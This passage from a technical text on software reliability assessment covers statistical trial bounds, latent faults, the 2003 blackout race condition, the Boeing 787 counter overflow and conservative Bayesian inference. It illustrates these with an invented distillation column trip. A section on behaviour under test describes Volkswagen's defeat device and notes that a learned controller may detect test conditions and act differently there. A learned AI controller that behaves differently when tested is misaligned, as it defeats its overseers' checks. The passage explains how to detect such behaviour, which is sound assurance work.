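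The team counted none of the 61 as failures. All the late trips involved outlet temperature and all the early ones inlet pressure, as one would expect if those signals were slightly inaccurate. Correcting for measured inaccuracies in the input and output modules eliminated all the late trips and all but four of the early ones. This explanation is plausible, but some of the inaccurate modules belonged to the controller itself and could also delay a trip in service. A better reason for accepting most of the late trips is that the design allowed a delay of 1.13 seconds for high temperature, while the test allowed only half a second.

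The bound depends heavily on which trials count as failures. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the 95% bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the unexplained failure to trip counted, it would be 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. If all 45 late trips counted, it would be about 5.8 × 10⁻³, 19 times the failure-free bound. Testers should therefore define a failure before they see any results, including how late a trip must be to count as one.

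The failure probability of 10⁻⁴ that Chu and colleagues report is an average, not a 95% bound. They initially treated every value from zero to one as equally likely. After n failure-free trials, this gives an expected failure probability of 1/(n + 2), which in their case is almost exactly 10⁻⁴. A 95% bound of 10⁻⁴ would have required 30,000 failure-free trials.

The trials also only partly matched the reactor's real conditions. Every simulated accident began at full power. The testers held most of the controller's 235 inputs at fixed dummy values, because only a few affect the shutdown function. The simulation modelled the secondary and tertiary cooling circuits crudely, although Chu and colleagues acknowledge that failures there may be among the main causes of the power rises they studied. They describe the work as a demonstration of the method, and more detailed simulation could remove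 some of these limits. Until then, the bound applies only to the simulated accidents, and the real PFD could be higher.

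## Why latent faults pass tests

Suppose the program in the invented trip has a fault that one demand in 10,000 triggers. The chance that it stays hidden through 1,500 trials is

(1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

A fault that appears in about one of every 10,000 trials has a 30% chance of going undetected in 12,000 trials. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 trials, or three weeks of continuous testing at one minute per trial.

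On its own this fault is tolerable, because it uses only a twentieth of the trip's target of 2 × 10⁻³. But 20 such faults in the program, each triggered by different demands, would use the whole target. On average, 1,500 trials would expose about three of them, and fixing those three would still leave a PFD of 1.7 × 10⁻³. A single fault with the same total effect would be easier to deal with, because the trials would have a 95% chance of exposing it and one repair would remove it.

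### Rare faults in IBM software

In real programs, some faults cause failures thousands of times more often than others. Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known evidence in 1984, using customers' reports of design errors in IBM software from 1975 to 1980. He sorted the faults in nine products into eight classes by the mean time each would take to cause a problem. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reproduces his table. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the class that caused problems least often, with a mean time of 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. About 1% or fewer were in the class that caused problems most often, with a mean time of 19 months.

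The rare faults caused few of the failures. In the first product, the rarest third of the faults accounted for less than 1% of the expected failures. The two most frequent classes contained under 2% of the faults but accounted for about two-thirds of the expected failures. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) concludes from the same data that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, but it treats a third of the faults as though they caused a third of the failures, which Adams's figures do not support for a new program.

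Rare faults matter more once programmers have fixed the frequent ones. The next table is for an invented program with 100 faults, distributed like those in Adams's first product. Programmers are assumed to fix each fault correctly the first time it causes a failure.

| Months of use | Faults left | Expected failures per 1,000 months | Share from faults that appear once in 500 years or less |
|---|---|---|---|
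| 0 | 100 | 87 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 83 | 9.3 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 49 | 2.0 | 99% |

The first 1,000 months of use make the program about nine times more reliable. The next 9,000 improve it less than fivefold, and half the faults remain. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives a similar example from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

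### A bound on the faults that remain

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived an upper limit on the failure rate that the remaining faults can cause. Calculating it requires only the number of faults at the start and the length of testing or use.

Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ per hour. The chance that it survives T hours without causing one is e^(−λT). If it does cause one, a programmer fixes it and it contributes nothing afterwards. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is therefore

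λe^(−λT).

This is small for a frequent fault, which testing has almost certainly exposed, and small for a very rare fault, which hardly ever causes a failure. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

e^(−λT)(1 − λT) = 0, so λ = 1/T.

A fault with that rate contributes 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, and no fault can contribute more. If the program started with N faults, its expected failure rate is at most

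N/(eT).

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) showed that the same bound applies per demand if T is the number of trials. After 1,500 trials of the invented trip, the worst possible fault is one triggered by about 1 in 1,500 demands. It has a 37% chance of surviving the trials and adds an average of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the PFD, compared with 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the once-in-10,000 fault.

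If the trip's program began with two faults, the bound after 1,500 trials is 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, about a quarter of the figure from the rule of three. Unlike that figure, N/(eT) limits an average, so an individual program can be worse, and the bound is only as good as the estimate of N. Ladkin and three colleagues agreed in 2004 that good practice leaves fewer than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. The best result Ladkin knew of was 0.04 per thousand, on a smart card project. If the trip's program has 2,000 lines, those rates put N at 2 or at 0.08, which changes the bound by a factor of 25. Defect counts can also be too low, because they leave out faults that have never appeared. N may reasonably be below one for a short program, and *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extended the theory to programs that probably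 have no defects.

The derivation assumes that each fault's failure rate stays constant, which requires a stable operational profile. It also assumes that every failure is immediately followed by a correct repair, and that repairing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens if these assumptions fail. If programmers need to see d failures before they can diagnose a fault, the bound rises to Nd/(eT). If a repair introduces a new fault, T for that fault is measured from the repair, so a fix made the day before certification has had almost no testing. If the plant enters a new mode of operation, T starts from zero for the faults that only that mode can trigger.

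Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with failure records from several systems, including telephone exchanges in the field. In most of the results, reliability was better than the bound predicted, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. It occasionally fell below the prediction, apparently when new installations used the software in new ways. For most of these systems they set N at 1.5 times the number of faults already found, whereas an assessor has to choose N before the faults appear.

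### Combinations missing from the trials

The bound covers faults that the trials could have triggered. Many latent faults go undetected because the trials had little or no chance of triggering them.

Suppose the invented controller makes a dangerous move only when the condenser is partly blocked, the cooling water is warm and the feed has just changed. If testers choose these conditions independently, with frequencies of 1 in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 50, all three coincide on average once in 10,000 trials. On the real column they may coincide more often, because the deposits that block the condenser can build up faster in warm water. Testers can therefore get each condition's frequency right and still test the dangerous combination too rarely.

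Failures soon after a change in use are a sign of this problem. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 37 seconds after launch in 1996. According to Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems*, its inertial reference system came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, and no one had tested it under the new rocket's greater acceleration.

Bishop calculated how much a change in use can worsen the bound for a small program with two branches of equal length. If 99% of tests go down one branch and real use is evenly split, the bound becomes 17 times worse. If the tests are evenly split, no change in real use worsens it. The calculation assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs. Bishop acknowledges that loops, shared subroutines and linked decisions usually make a perfectly even test impossible.

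Combinatorial testing covers missing combinations of conditions far more efficiently than waiting for rare ones to come up by chance. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways, but 12 well-chosen tests include every combination of any three of them. However, a tester must first list the conditions, and a list made for Ariane 4 would not have included Ariane 5's acceleration.

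### A counter on the Boeing 787

Some faults appear only after a program has run for a long time, because its internal state changes gradually until something breaks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described one in a Boeing 787 directive published on 1 May 2015 (Federal Register, 2015). A software counter in each generator control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then went into failsafe mode. If the four main units, which control the engine-mounted generators, had been powered up at the same time, they would all shut down together and the aircraft would lose all alternating current, regardless of the phase of flight.

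The FAA did not explain the 248-day limit. The software probably counted hundredths of a second in a 32-bit signed number, which reaches its largest value after 248.6 days.

A test that began with freshly started units would have had to run for 248 days to expose this fault. As with the leap-day fault, testing more copies would not have helped, because every copy would fail on day 248. The spare units gave no protection because they ran the same counter from the same starting time.

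Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. The FAA judged it urgent enough to skip the usual public consultation, and ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which took about an hour each time. An airline that missed one power-down would still have reached the next one eight days before the fault could occur. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later gave airlines a year to install new software that fixed the fault permanently.

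Engineers should suspect this kind of fault if a restart cures a problem, or if memory use or response times gradually rise as a program runs. A soak test, which runs the system continuously for weeks or months, can reveal it. Engineers can also start a counter just below its limit and watch it overflow within minutes, but only if they know the counter exists.

Regular restarts can hide the fault for years. If the example column shuts down every autumn and a technician reboots the trip's logic solver, a counter that overflows after 400 days is always reset in time. It will overflow once the owner extends the interval between shutdowns to two years.

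### Races and the 2003 blackout

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the timing of two processes that share data. An Electronic Design article by the software engineer Chris Hobbs describes a tiny program in which two threads each add one to a shared number ten times. The final number can be as low as 2, but Hobbs ran the program 10,000 times and always got a result between 10 and 20, the range that seems certain at first.

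The final number is 2 if the threads run in the following order. Thread A reads the number as 0 and pauses. Thread B adds one nine times, bringing the number to 9. A then completes its first addition by writing 1. B reads that 1 and pauses while A does its other nine additions. Finally, B adds one to the 1 it read and writes 2. Hobbs reports that teachers used this program as a class exercise for years before a student noticed the error.

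A race condition in alarm software contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how the alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped shortly after 14:14. The computer system kept collecting accurate measurements, but it had no alarm to warn operators that the alarms had stopped. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. The operators discounted phone calls about the growing trouble because their screens seemed to show a healthy grid.

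Engineers at GE Energy, which had supplied the software, needed about eight weeks to find the fault, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). For a period of only milliseconds, two processes could write to the same data at once, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The engineers reproduced the failure by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms.

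Mike Unum, a GE manager, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. Three million failure-free hours support a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in 114 years at a single control centre such as FirstEnergy's. But GE had more than 100 utility customers, and 100 systems running all year accumulate 876,000 hours. The same bound therefore allows nearly one failure a year across the fleet, so the eventual failure is compatible with the long clean record. Counting the Ohio failure, a simple estimate is one failure in three million hours, or one every three to four years across 100 systems.

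The record is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. The race required an unusual burst of alarms, so quiet hours hardly tested it. If only one hour in 1,000 were busy enough (an invented figure), the record would contain 3,000 relevant hours, and the bound for a busy hour, when operators most need their alarms, would be 10⁻³. The three million hours were free only of this failure. FirstEnergy staff told the Task Force that the alarm program had failed before in other ways.

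Bishop and Bloomfield's bound accounts for the other faults. The alarm routine had about a million lines of code. At one defect per thousand lines, it would contain 1,000 faults. After three million hours, the bound is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, or about one failure a year at each control centre. Many of those failures might be minor, and the true rate was probably lower.

The software was only one of several causes. GE Energy (2004) objected to reports that its program had caused the blackout, and pointed out that operators still had access to accurate information. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability organisation NERC, identifies the operators' poor awareness of the grid's condition as a cause, and the computer and alarm failures as direct contributors to that poor awareness. Both positions fit the Task Force's account, in which the data were available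 but nobody knew to look for them.

Unum doubted that more testing would have found the race. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed developers for ignoring a large body of research on building robust software. Unum is probably right about repeating ordinary tests, but GE's engineers did reproduce the fault once they slowed the program down. Failures that no one can reproduce are a common sign of a race. Testers can look for races in advance by adding delays at different points or overloading the processor. Another option is model checking, in which a tool systematically explores the possible orders of events. Hobbs reports that model checking immediately found a 90-step route to the result 2 in his example, which has more than 77,000 states. A million-line alarm program has far more, so engineers would have to analyse a simplified model or only the parts that share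 data.

### Faults exposed by another failure

FirstEnergy had a backup server for its alarm program. When the primary server failed at 14:41, the software moved automatically to the backup. The alarm program had already stalled and remained stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This weakness in the switchover did no harm as long as the primary server worked.

The failed servers also drove several paper charts in the control room. The paper kept moving, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurements, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

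The invented trip could have a similar fault if its program kept using the last good pressure reading whenever the transmitter's signal dropped out. If the signal failed while the column was at 4 bar, the logic solver would keep using 4 bar even after the real pressure climbed past 6. The trip would still pass all 1,500 simulated pressure rises because the signal works in every one.

Fault injection addresses this problem by deliberately causing failures. A tester could disconnect the transmitter during a pressure rise, or stall FirstEnergy's alarm program and then force the switch to the backup. Without such tests, the best clue is often an old maintenance record of a routine component failure that led to behaviour nobody could explain. Diagnostics need fault injection too, because a failed diagnostic has no effect until the equipment it monitors fails. Gofore expects the third edition of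 IEC 61508 to clarify how to handle such dormant failures.

The number of possible tests grows quickly when failures are combined. A system with 50 components has 50 single failures to inject but 1,225 pairs, and the effect may depend on when each failure happens. Testers can shorten the list by concentrating on components that share a power supply, a cable or a program, because those are more likely to fail together.

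### Failures recorded as passes

At 15:08 on the day of the blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff finished restarting the primary server. Diagnostics showed that the computer and all the expected processes were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms remained frozen. The staff had not asked the control room whether alarms were arriving, and they did not learn of the alarm failure until 15:42.

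The check measured whether the program was running, not whether it was delivering alarms. A silent alarm system looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the program has failed. A better check would have sent a test alarm through the whole system and required an operator to confirm that it arrived.

A pass criterion for the invented trip could have the same weakness. If the test computer records a pass as soon as the logic solver commands the valve to close, it will also pass a program that cancels the command two seconds later. The valve would start to close and then reopen, and steam would keep flowing.

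Engineers can test the criterion by planting known faults in a copy of the program. If they plant 20 and the test computer reports only 16, they should examine the four it missed. The 80% detection rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. The people who wrote the criterion may overlook the same things when choosing which faults to plant, so it helps to have someone else choose them.

### Different behaviour under test

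In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The software detected the test from signs such as steering position, speed and air pressure. It ran the full emissions controls during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have produced the same clean result. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on the road.

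The same thing can happen without intent to deceive. Monitoring software can slow a program enough to prevent a race condition. Rebooting the logic solver before every trial similarly hides the stuck start-up timer. A learned controller may also pick up on a difference between simulation and plant that nobody programmed it to detect.

A gap between test results and plant records under similar conditions suggests that the controller behaves differently under test. On the invented column, engineers could record real sensor readings, replay them to the logic solver on the test bench, and compare its outputs with those from the plant. They could also check the trip in its normal operating mode, without any setting that identifies the session as a test. Both checks could miss software that recognised the test equipment in some other way, so an assessor who suspects deliberate recognition needs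 access to the code.

### Choosing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Wrong responses to failures that testers choose to cause | Faults that need no component failure, and failures nobody thought to inject |
| Soak test | Counters, memory use and delays that build up during the test | Anything that takes longer than the test, and rare combinations of conditions |
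| Combinatorial tests | Faults that depend on a few listed conditions | Unlisted conditions, and many faults that depend on order or timing |
| Code analysis | Overflows, unsafe sharing of data and blocked states, without waiting for them to happen | Mistakes in the requirements, and behaviour that the analysts' model leaves out |

Code analysis is probably the best place to start for the invented trip because the program is short. An analyst who asked whether anything could suppress the trip for more than thirty minutes would have a good chance of finding the stuck start-up timer. The same tools can check the ordinary software around the learned controller, but the controller's trained responses are much harder to analyse. Fault injection should come next, since disconnecting a transmitter takes minutes. A soak test takes longest, but it can run on a spare logic solver while other work continues.

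These methods don't directly give a PFD, but they can improve the estimate by removing faults before the statistical trials begin. In Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, halving N has the same effect as doubling T. If code analysis removed half the faults in the trip's program, it would lower the bound as much as adding 1,500 trials to the first 1,500. Bishop and Bloomfield see this as a numerical justification for standards that require careful development and limits on complexity. Analysis is far more useful for a fault that the test equipment can never trigger.

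## Adding other evidence to trial results and updating after changes

The rule of three uses only the number of failure-free trials, but an assessor of the invented trip has other evidence. The program is short, an analyst has checked that nothing can suppress the trip for more than thirty minutes, and the supplier may have delivered similar programs before. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with trial results and helps the assessor decide how much of an old record still counts after the software changes.

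### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each PFD is before the trials. Values that made the trial results unlikely then lose plausibility. If f(p) is the prior density, the distribution after n failure-free trials, called the posterior, is

(1 − p)ⁿ f(p) ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp.

The earlier example of 1,000 suppliers' programs used the same reasoning. The prior was a 10% chance that a program was perfect and a 90% chance that its PFD was 2 × 10⁻³. After 1,500 clean trials, the chance that it was perfect rose to about 69%.

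An assessor with no relevant evidence might treat every PFD from zero to one as equally likely. The chance that the next m demands all succeed is then

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

which is almost exactly one half when m equals n. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made this argument against relying on test records alone. Without strong prior evidence, a failure-free run supports only about an even chance of another run as long. For a system that acts continuously, T clean years give a chance of T/(T + S) of S more, so the owner of the invented column would need 285 clean years to be 95% sure of another 15.

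Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no available combination of testing, redundancy and good practice could demonstrate that complex software meets targets such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Other authors often credit them with proposing a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they had never proposed one, and that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence anyone can collect about it.

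### One belief and its worst case

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of PFDs, but experts find it hard to justify even one or two such probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the beliefs an assessor can defend. It then uses whichever of the priors that fit those beliefs leads to the least favourable conclusion.

The idea grew out of reasoning engineers already used. The primary protection system at Sizewell B originally needed a PFD of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant relaxed the requirement to 10⁻³, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. At one stage the argument seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴, so they could safely treat 10⁻³ as true. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based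 Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows when that argument holds.

Let an assessor say only that the PFD is at most y, with confidence 1 − x. The worst prior that fits this statement puts the whole 1 − x at y, the highest value allowed, and the remaining x at a PFD of one, meaning a program that always fails. The expected PFD is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For this to be 10⁻³ when y is 10⁻⁴, x must be about 9 × 10⁻⁴. The assessor therefore needs 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴ before treating 10⁻³ as true, which is far more than "reasonably confident". Lowering y hardly helps, because x alone must stay below the claim. For the invented trip's target of 2 × 10⁻³, an assessor could have at most 0.2% doubt, even if they were 99.8% confident that the program was perfect.

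Successful trials quickly lower the worst-case expected PFD, because a program that always fails can't pass even one. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor with 99% confidence in a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The worst-case expected PFD is 1.05 × 10⁻² before any trials and 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ after only 50 successful ones. However, this result depends mostly on the 99% confidence, which somebody has to justify. The worst-case expected PFD also never falls below 5 × 10⁻⁴, however many trials succeed, because the worst case places all the favourable belief at that value.

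### The chance that a program has no faults

An assessor can get past that floor with some prior confidence, θ, that the program has no faults at all. A faultless program passes every trial, so its weight stays at θ. In the worst case, the remaining 1 − θ sits at a PFD just above the limit b, since a program there is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing. After n clean trials its weight has shrunk to (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ. The assessor's confidence that the PFD is within the limit is therefore at least

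θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This is a special case of a theorem that appears in Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Setting the confidence to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ [−ln(1 − b)].

The table applies this to the invented trip. The last column uses the stricter limit left for program errors once the hardware has taken its share of the target:

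| Prior confidence θ | Clean trials for a PFD of 2 × 10⁻³ | Clean trials for a PFD of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,569 | 20,565 |
| 0.5 | 1,471 | 11,777 |
| 0.9 | 374 | 2,989 |
| Classical 95% bound | 1,497 | 11,982 |

An assessor who gives the program a 50% chance of being faultless needs about as many trials as the classical method requires, while one who gives it a 10% chance needs over a thousand more. At θ = 0.95 the formula requires no trials, so anyone who proposes a value that high should have to defend it in detail.

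Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for θ. Careful specification, review and proof aim to remove every fault, so they support the claim that none remain, but they give no direct evidence for a particular failure rate such as 10⁻³. Bishop and colleagues likewise expect experts to be more comfortable saying that a simple, formally verified program may have no faults than saying that a complex one certainly has faults but almost never fails.

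A value for θ can come from a track record. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes one way to interpret θ, as the share of programs of similar size and function, built with the same methods, that have no faults. The chapter also lists reasons why a formally verified program might still be imperfect. The proof tool may be unsound, the requirements may be misunderstood, or the specification may be wrong, inconsistent or incomplete. An assessor can estimate a probability for each, but the records needed to do so are poor. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

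The defect rates used earlier give a rough check on θ. They gave the invented trip's program an average of 0.08 or 2 faults. If the average is 0.08, the chance of any fault is at most 8%, so θ is at least 0.92 and about 250 trials are enough. If the average is 2 and faults occur independently, θ is about 0.14 and the trip needs about 2,400 trials. Both values of θ are probably too high because the rates leave out undiscovered defects.

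### Worst cases over many priors

If a program fails even once, it is not fault-free, and θ no longer helps. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general problem that allows for failures. An assessor divides the possible PFDs into ranges and gives each a probability. The paper then finds the prior that matches these probabilities and gives the lowest probability that the next m demands will all succeed.

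Salako and Muhammad compared the result with a prior in which every PFD is equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 clean demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. They then specified only the prior's probabilities for a PFD below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, reaching the same 99% took 46,861 clean demands. Their formula puts nearly all the prior probability at a PFD of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is low enough that a long clean run is possible but high enough that one of the next 46 demands could fail. About nine-tenths of the clean demands required in the worst case are therefore needed because the shape of the prior within each range is unknown.

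With one failure, the requirement rises to 9,229 demands under the equal-likelihood prior and 52,320 in the worst case. With nine failures, it rises to 46,239 and 245,460. Some sets of beliefs make the claim unreachable. For example, if the boundary at 10⁻⁴ were at 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead, the 99% could never be reached after a single failure, because the worst case would then allow a PFD of 3 × 10⁻⁴ or above however many successes followed.

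Under the equal-likelihood prior, an engineer who fixes a fault after one failure and restarts the count needs 4,602 further successes, so the total is at most 9,204 demands and could be much lower if the failure came early. Counting the failure and assuming that the repair changed nothing takes 9,229 demands. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and David Wright that recommends the second approach as more conservative. Even this doesn't cover the worst case, because a repair can make a program worse, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that the possible harm has no upper limit.

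### When one trial resembles the next

All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens if an assessor doubts this. Alongside the PFD, they included a second unknown, the chance that the trial after a failure also fails. The trials are independent if that chance equals the PFD, but successes and failures come in clusters if it is higher.

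In the extreme case, every trial has the same result as the first. A program with a PFD of just over 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of trials. This could happen if the test cases were all easier than real demands, or if the test computer recorded every response as correct.

Salako and Zhao modelled three assessors who were initially 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the PFD was at most 10⁻⁴. Each gave a 5% probability to clustering and another 5% to the opposite pattern, in which results tend to alternate. As clean trials accumulated, each assessor's worst-case confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. Beyond a certain point, a bad program in a faulty test explained an unbroken run of successes better than a good program did. The possibility of alternating results made no noticeable difference.

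Confidence does not collapse in this way if the program may be fault-free, but it stops rising. Salako and Zhao's other paper gives the limit for a very long clean run as

θ ÷ [θ + (1 − b)φ],

where φ is the prior probability of clustering. With θ at 0.5 and φ at 0.05, confidence in the invented trip could never exceed 91%, so the 95% target would be unreachable. The assessor would have to reduce φ to about 0.026 by investigating the test equipment, for instance by planting faults to see whether it reports them. Isolated failures can paradoxically help here. They show that results do change from one trial to the next, and with enough later successes, confidence can then approach certainty.

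### Longer exposure in stages

An owner can also use a system while gathering evidence about it, starting with a short period of supervised operation and extending it if nothing goes wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a 2022 method of this kind, which Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini call confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, CBI gives a lower limit on the chance of safe operation over a fixed period ahead. The limit rises as safe operation accumulates, so the next period can be longer.

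The invented controller can illustrate the arithmetic. Let θ be the prior probability that it never drives the column to 6 bar, and suppose it has run for T years without doing so. If a controller that can do so has a rate λ, the chance of another S clean years is

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(T + S))] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λT)].

The assessor doesn't know λ and takes the value that makes this lowest. The result depends only on θ and on how S compares with T:

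| Prior | Next stage a tenth as long as the record | As long as the record | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.1 | 90% | 48% | 16% |
| θ = 0.5 | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| θ = 0.9 | 99.6% | 97% | 93% |
| Every rate equally likely | 91% | 50% | 9% |

The last row shows the even chance described by Littlewood and Strigini. Prior evidence matters most when the next stage is long, and matters little when that stage is much shorter than the record.

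If θ is 0.5 and the owner requires at least a 90% chance that each stage is clean, each stage can be about 46% as long as the whole record before it. A record of 35 days would grow to nearly a year in six stages. The chance of getting through all six could be as low as 60%, which is no better than approving the whole year at once. Staging does let the owner limit the consequences early on, when an excursion is most likely. The first stages can use a single column with an operator beside the steam valve, and the owner can stop as soon as one stage goes badly. Staging would be a poor reason to remove the trip during the later stages, because the table covers only how often the trip has to act, not what happens without it.

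### How much evidence survives a change

According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach*, an assessor cannot account for even a small difference in the software version or its conditions of use by slightly lowering confidence. This is because software contains many sharp decision points, so a small change to a program or its inputs can cause a large change in behaviour.

Later work on CBI lets assessors count evidence from before a change if they state how likely it is that the change did no harm. Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite studies by Robab Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that do this for autonomous vehicles, including one that also uses prior confidence that the system has no faults. A simplified calculation for the invented trip shows how the approach works.

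Suppose the original program had θ = 0.5 and passed 1,471 trials, just enough for 95% confidence. A programmer then modifies it. Let q be the probability that the change made no response worse, which for simplicity doesn't depend on whether the original had faults. The new version now has to pass m trials of its own. In the worst case there are three possibilities:

- The original had no faults and the change did no harm, so the new version passes everything. This has probability θq.
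- The original had a PFD just above the limit b, and the change neither helped nor harmed. The program had to survive both sets of trials, so the weight of this possibility is (1 − θ)q(1 − b)¹⁴⁷¹⁺ᵐ.
- The change introduced a fault that puts the PFD just above the limit. Only the new trials could have revealed it, so the weight is (1 − q)(1 − b)ᵐ.

Confidence in the new version is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. To restore it to 95%, the owner needs:

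| Confidence q that the change did no harm | New trials, counting the old record | New trials, ignoring the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 163 | 1,481 |
| 90% | 826 | 1,571 |
| 50% | 1,830 | 2,020 |

The old trials are still very useful after a change that almost certainly did no harm, but they are nearly useless if the change might well have done harm. A proof that a one-line correction left every other response unchanged would support a high q.

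Such a proof is unlikely for a retrained controller, but engineers could replay recorded plant data to the old and new versions and compare their moves. If the moves differed only slightly and always in a safer direction, that would support some confidence in the new version, but only for conditions in the recording. If the recording didn't include a partly blocked condenser, the comparison would provide no evidence about how the new version handles one. An assessor who can't defend any useful value of q has to start counting the 30 plant-years again. A change in the plant itself can also restart the count, if someone detects it.

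### Records that leave out how a system failed

In a study published in August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when operating records lack detail. Their example is an autonomous vehicle's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a hazard (a false negative). Some records distinguish the two, and others show only that a failure occurred.

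Before the data arrive, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and wants 95% confidence in a chosen limit afterwards. As long as no failures occur, the detail missing from one kind of record doesn't change the number of clean decisions required.

In one of the study's cases, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. Based on the detailed records, it then needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence. An analysis of the coarse records gives a number about a thousand times smaller, even though it also uses a worst-case method.

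The 10¹³ figure also depends on the belief that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor can defend a minimum only for the total failure probability, no finite number of successes is enough, because the worst case then includes a good monitor whose rare errors are all false positives. Such a monitor could never miss a hazard, so a single missed hazard rules it out and leaves only bad monitors as an explanation. An assessor using the coarse record wouldn't see this problem, because the record doesn't show that the failure was a missed hazard.

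Salako and Muhammad propose a method for records that nobody can improve. The assessor calculates confidence for every possible combination of failure types and uses the lowest value. With two unlabelled failures, there are three combinations to check.

Their numbers should not be carried over to other systems, because the vehicle targets were illustrative and not linked to accident rates. They also studied only missing labels, so the results don't cover wrong labels, uncounted failures or near misses. The lesson for the invented column is to record each event in enough detail before any failure happens, including the software version, the plant's operating mode, the sensor readings and the kind of error.

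Even a detailed log has gaps when another system intervenes. If a rule-based limit blocks one of the controller's moves, the log can't show whether the move would have taken the column to 6 bar. Salako and Muhammad describe researchers who reconstruct such cases in simulation from the data recorded just before the intervention. That may be the only option, but the answer then depends on the simulator.

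### Objections to the method

Critics often complain that priors are subjective. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners oppose any use of probability for design faults and regard it as an invitation to self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that even a dispute about the best development practices is partly about which practices more often produce a safe system.

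This is a good defence of using probability, but it gives an assessor no way to choose between a θ of 0.5 and 0.9, and that choice changes the invented trip's requirement from 1,471 trials to 374. The assessor should fix θ before the trials begin and show the result for a range of values. If the trip passes at every value the experts consider reasonable, they don't need to agree on one. If the outcome depends on θ, running the larger number of trials will often be quicker than agreeing on a value, since a thousand extra trials of the trip take less than a day.

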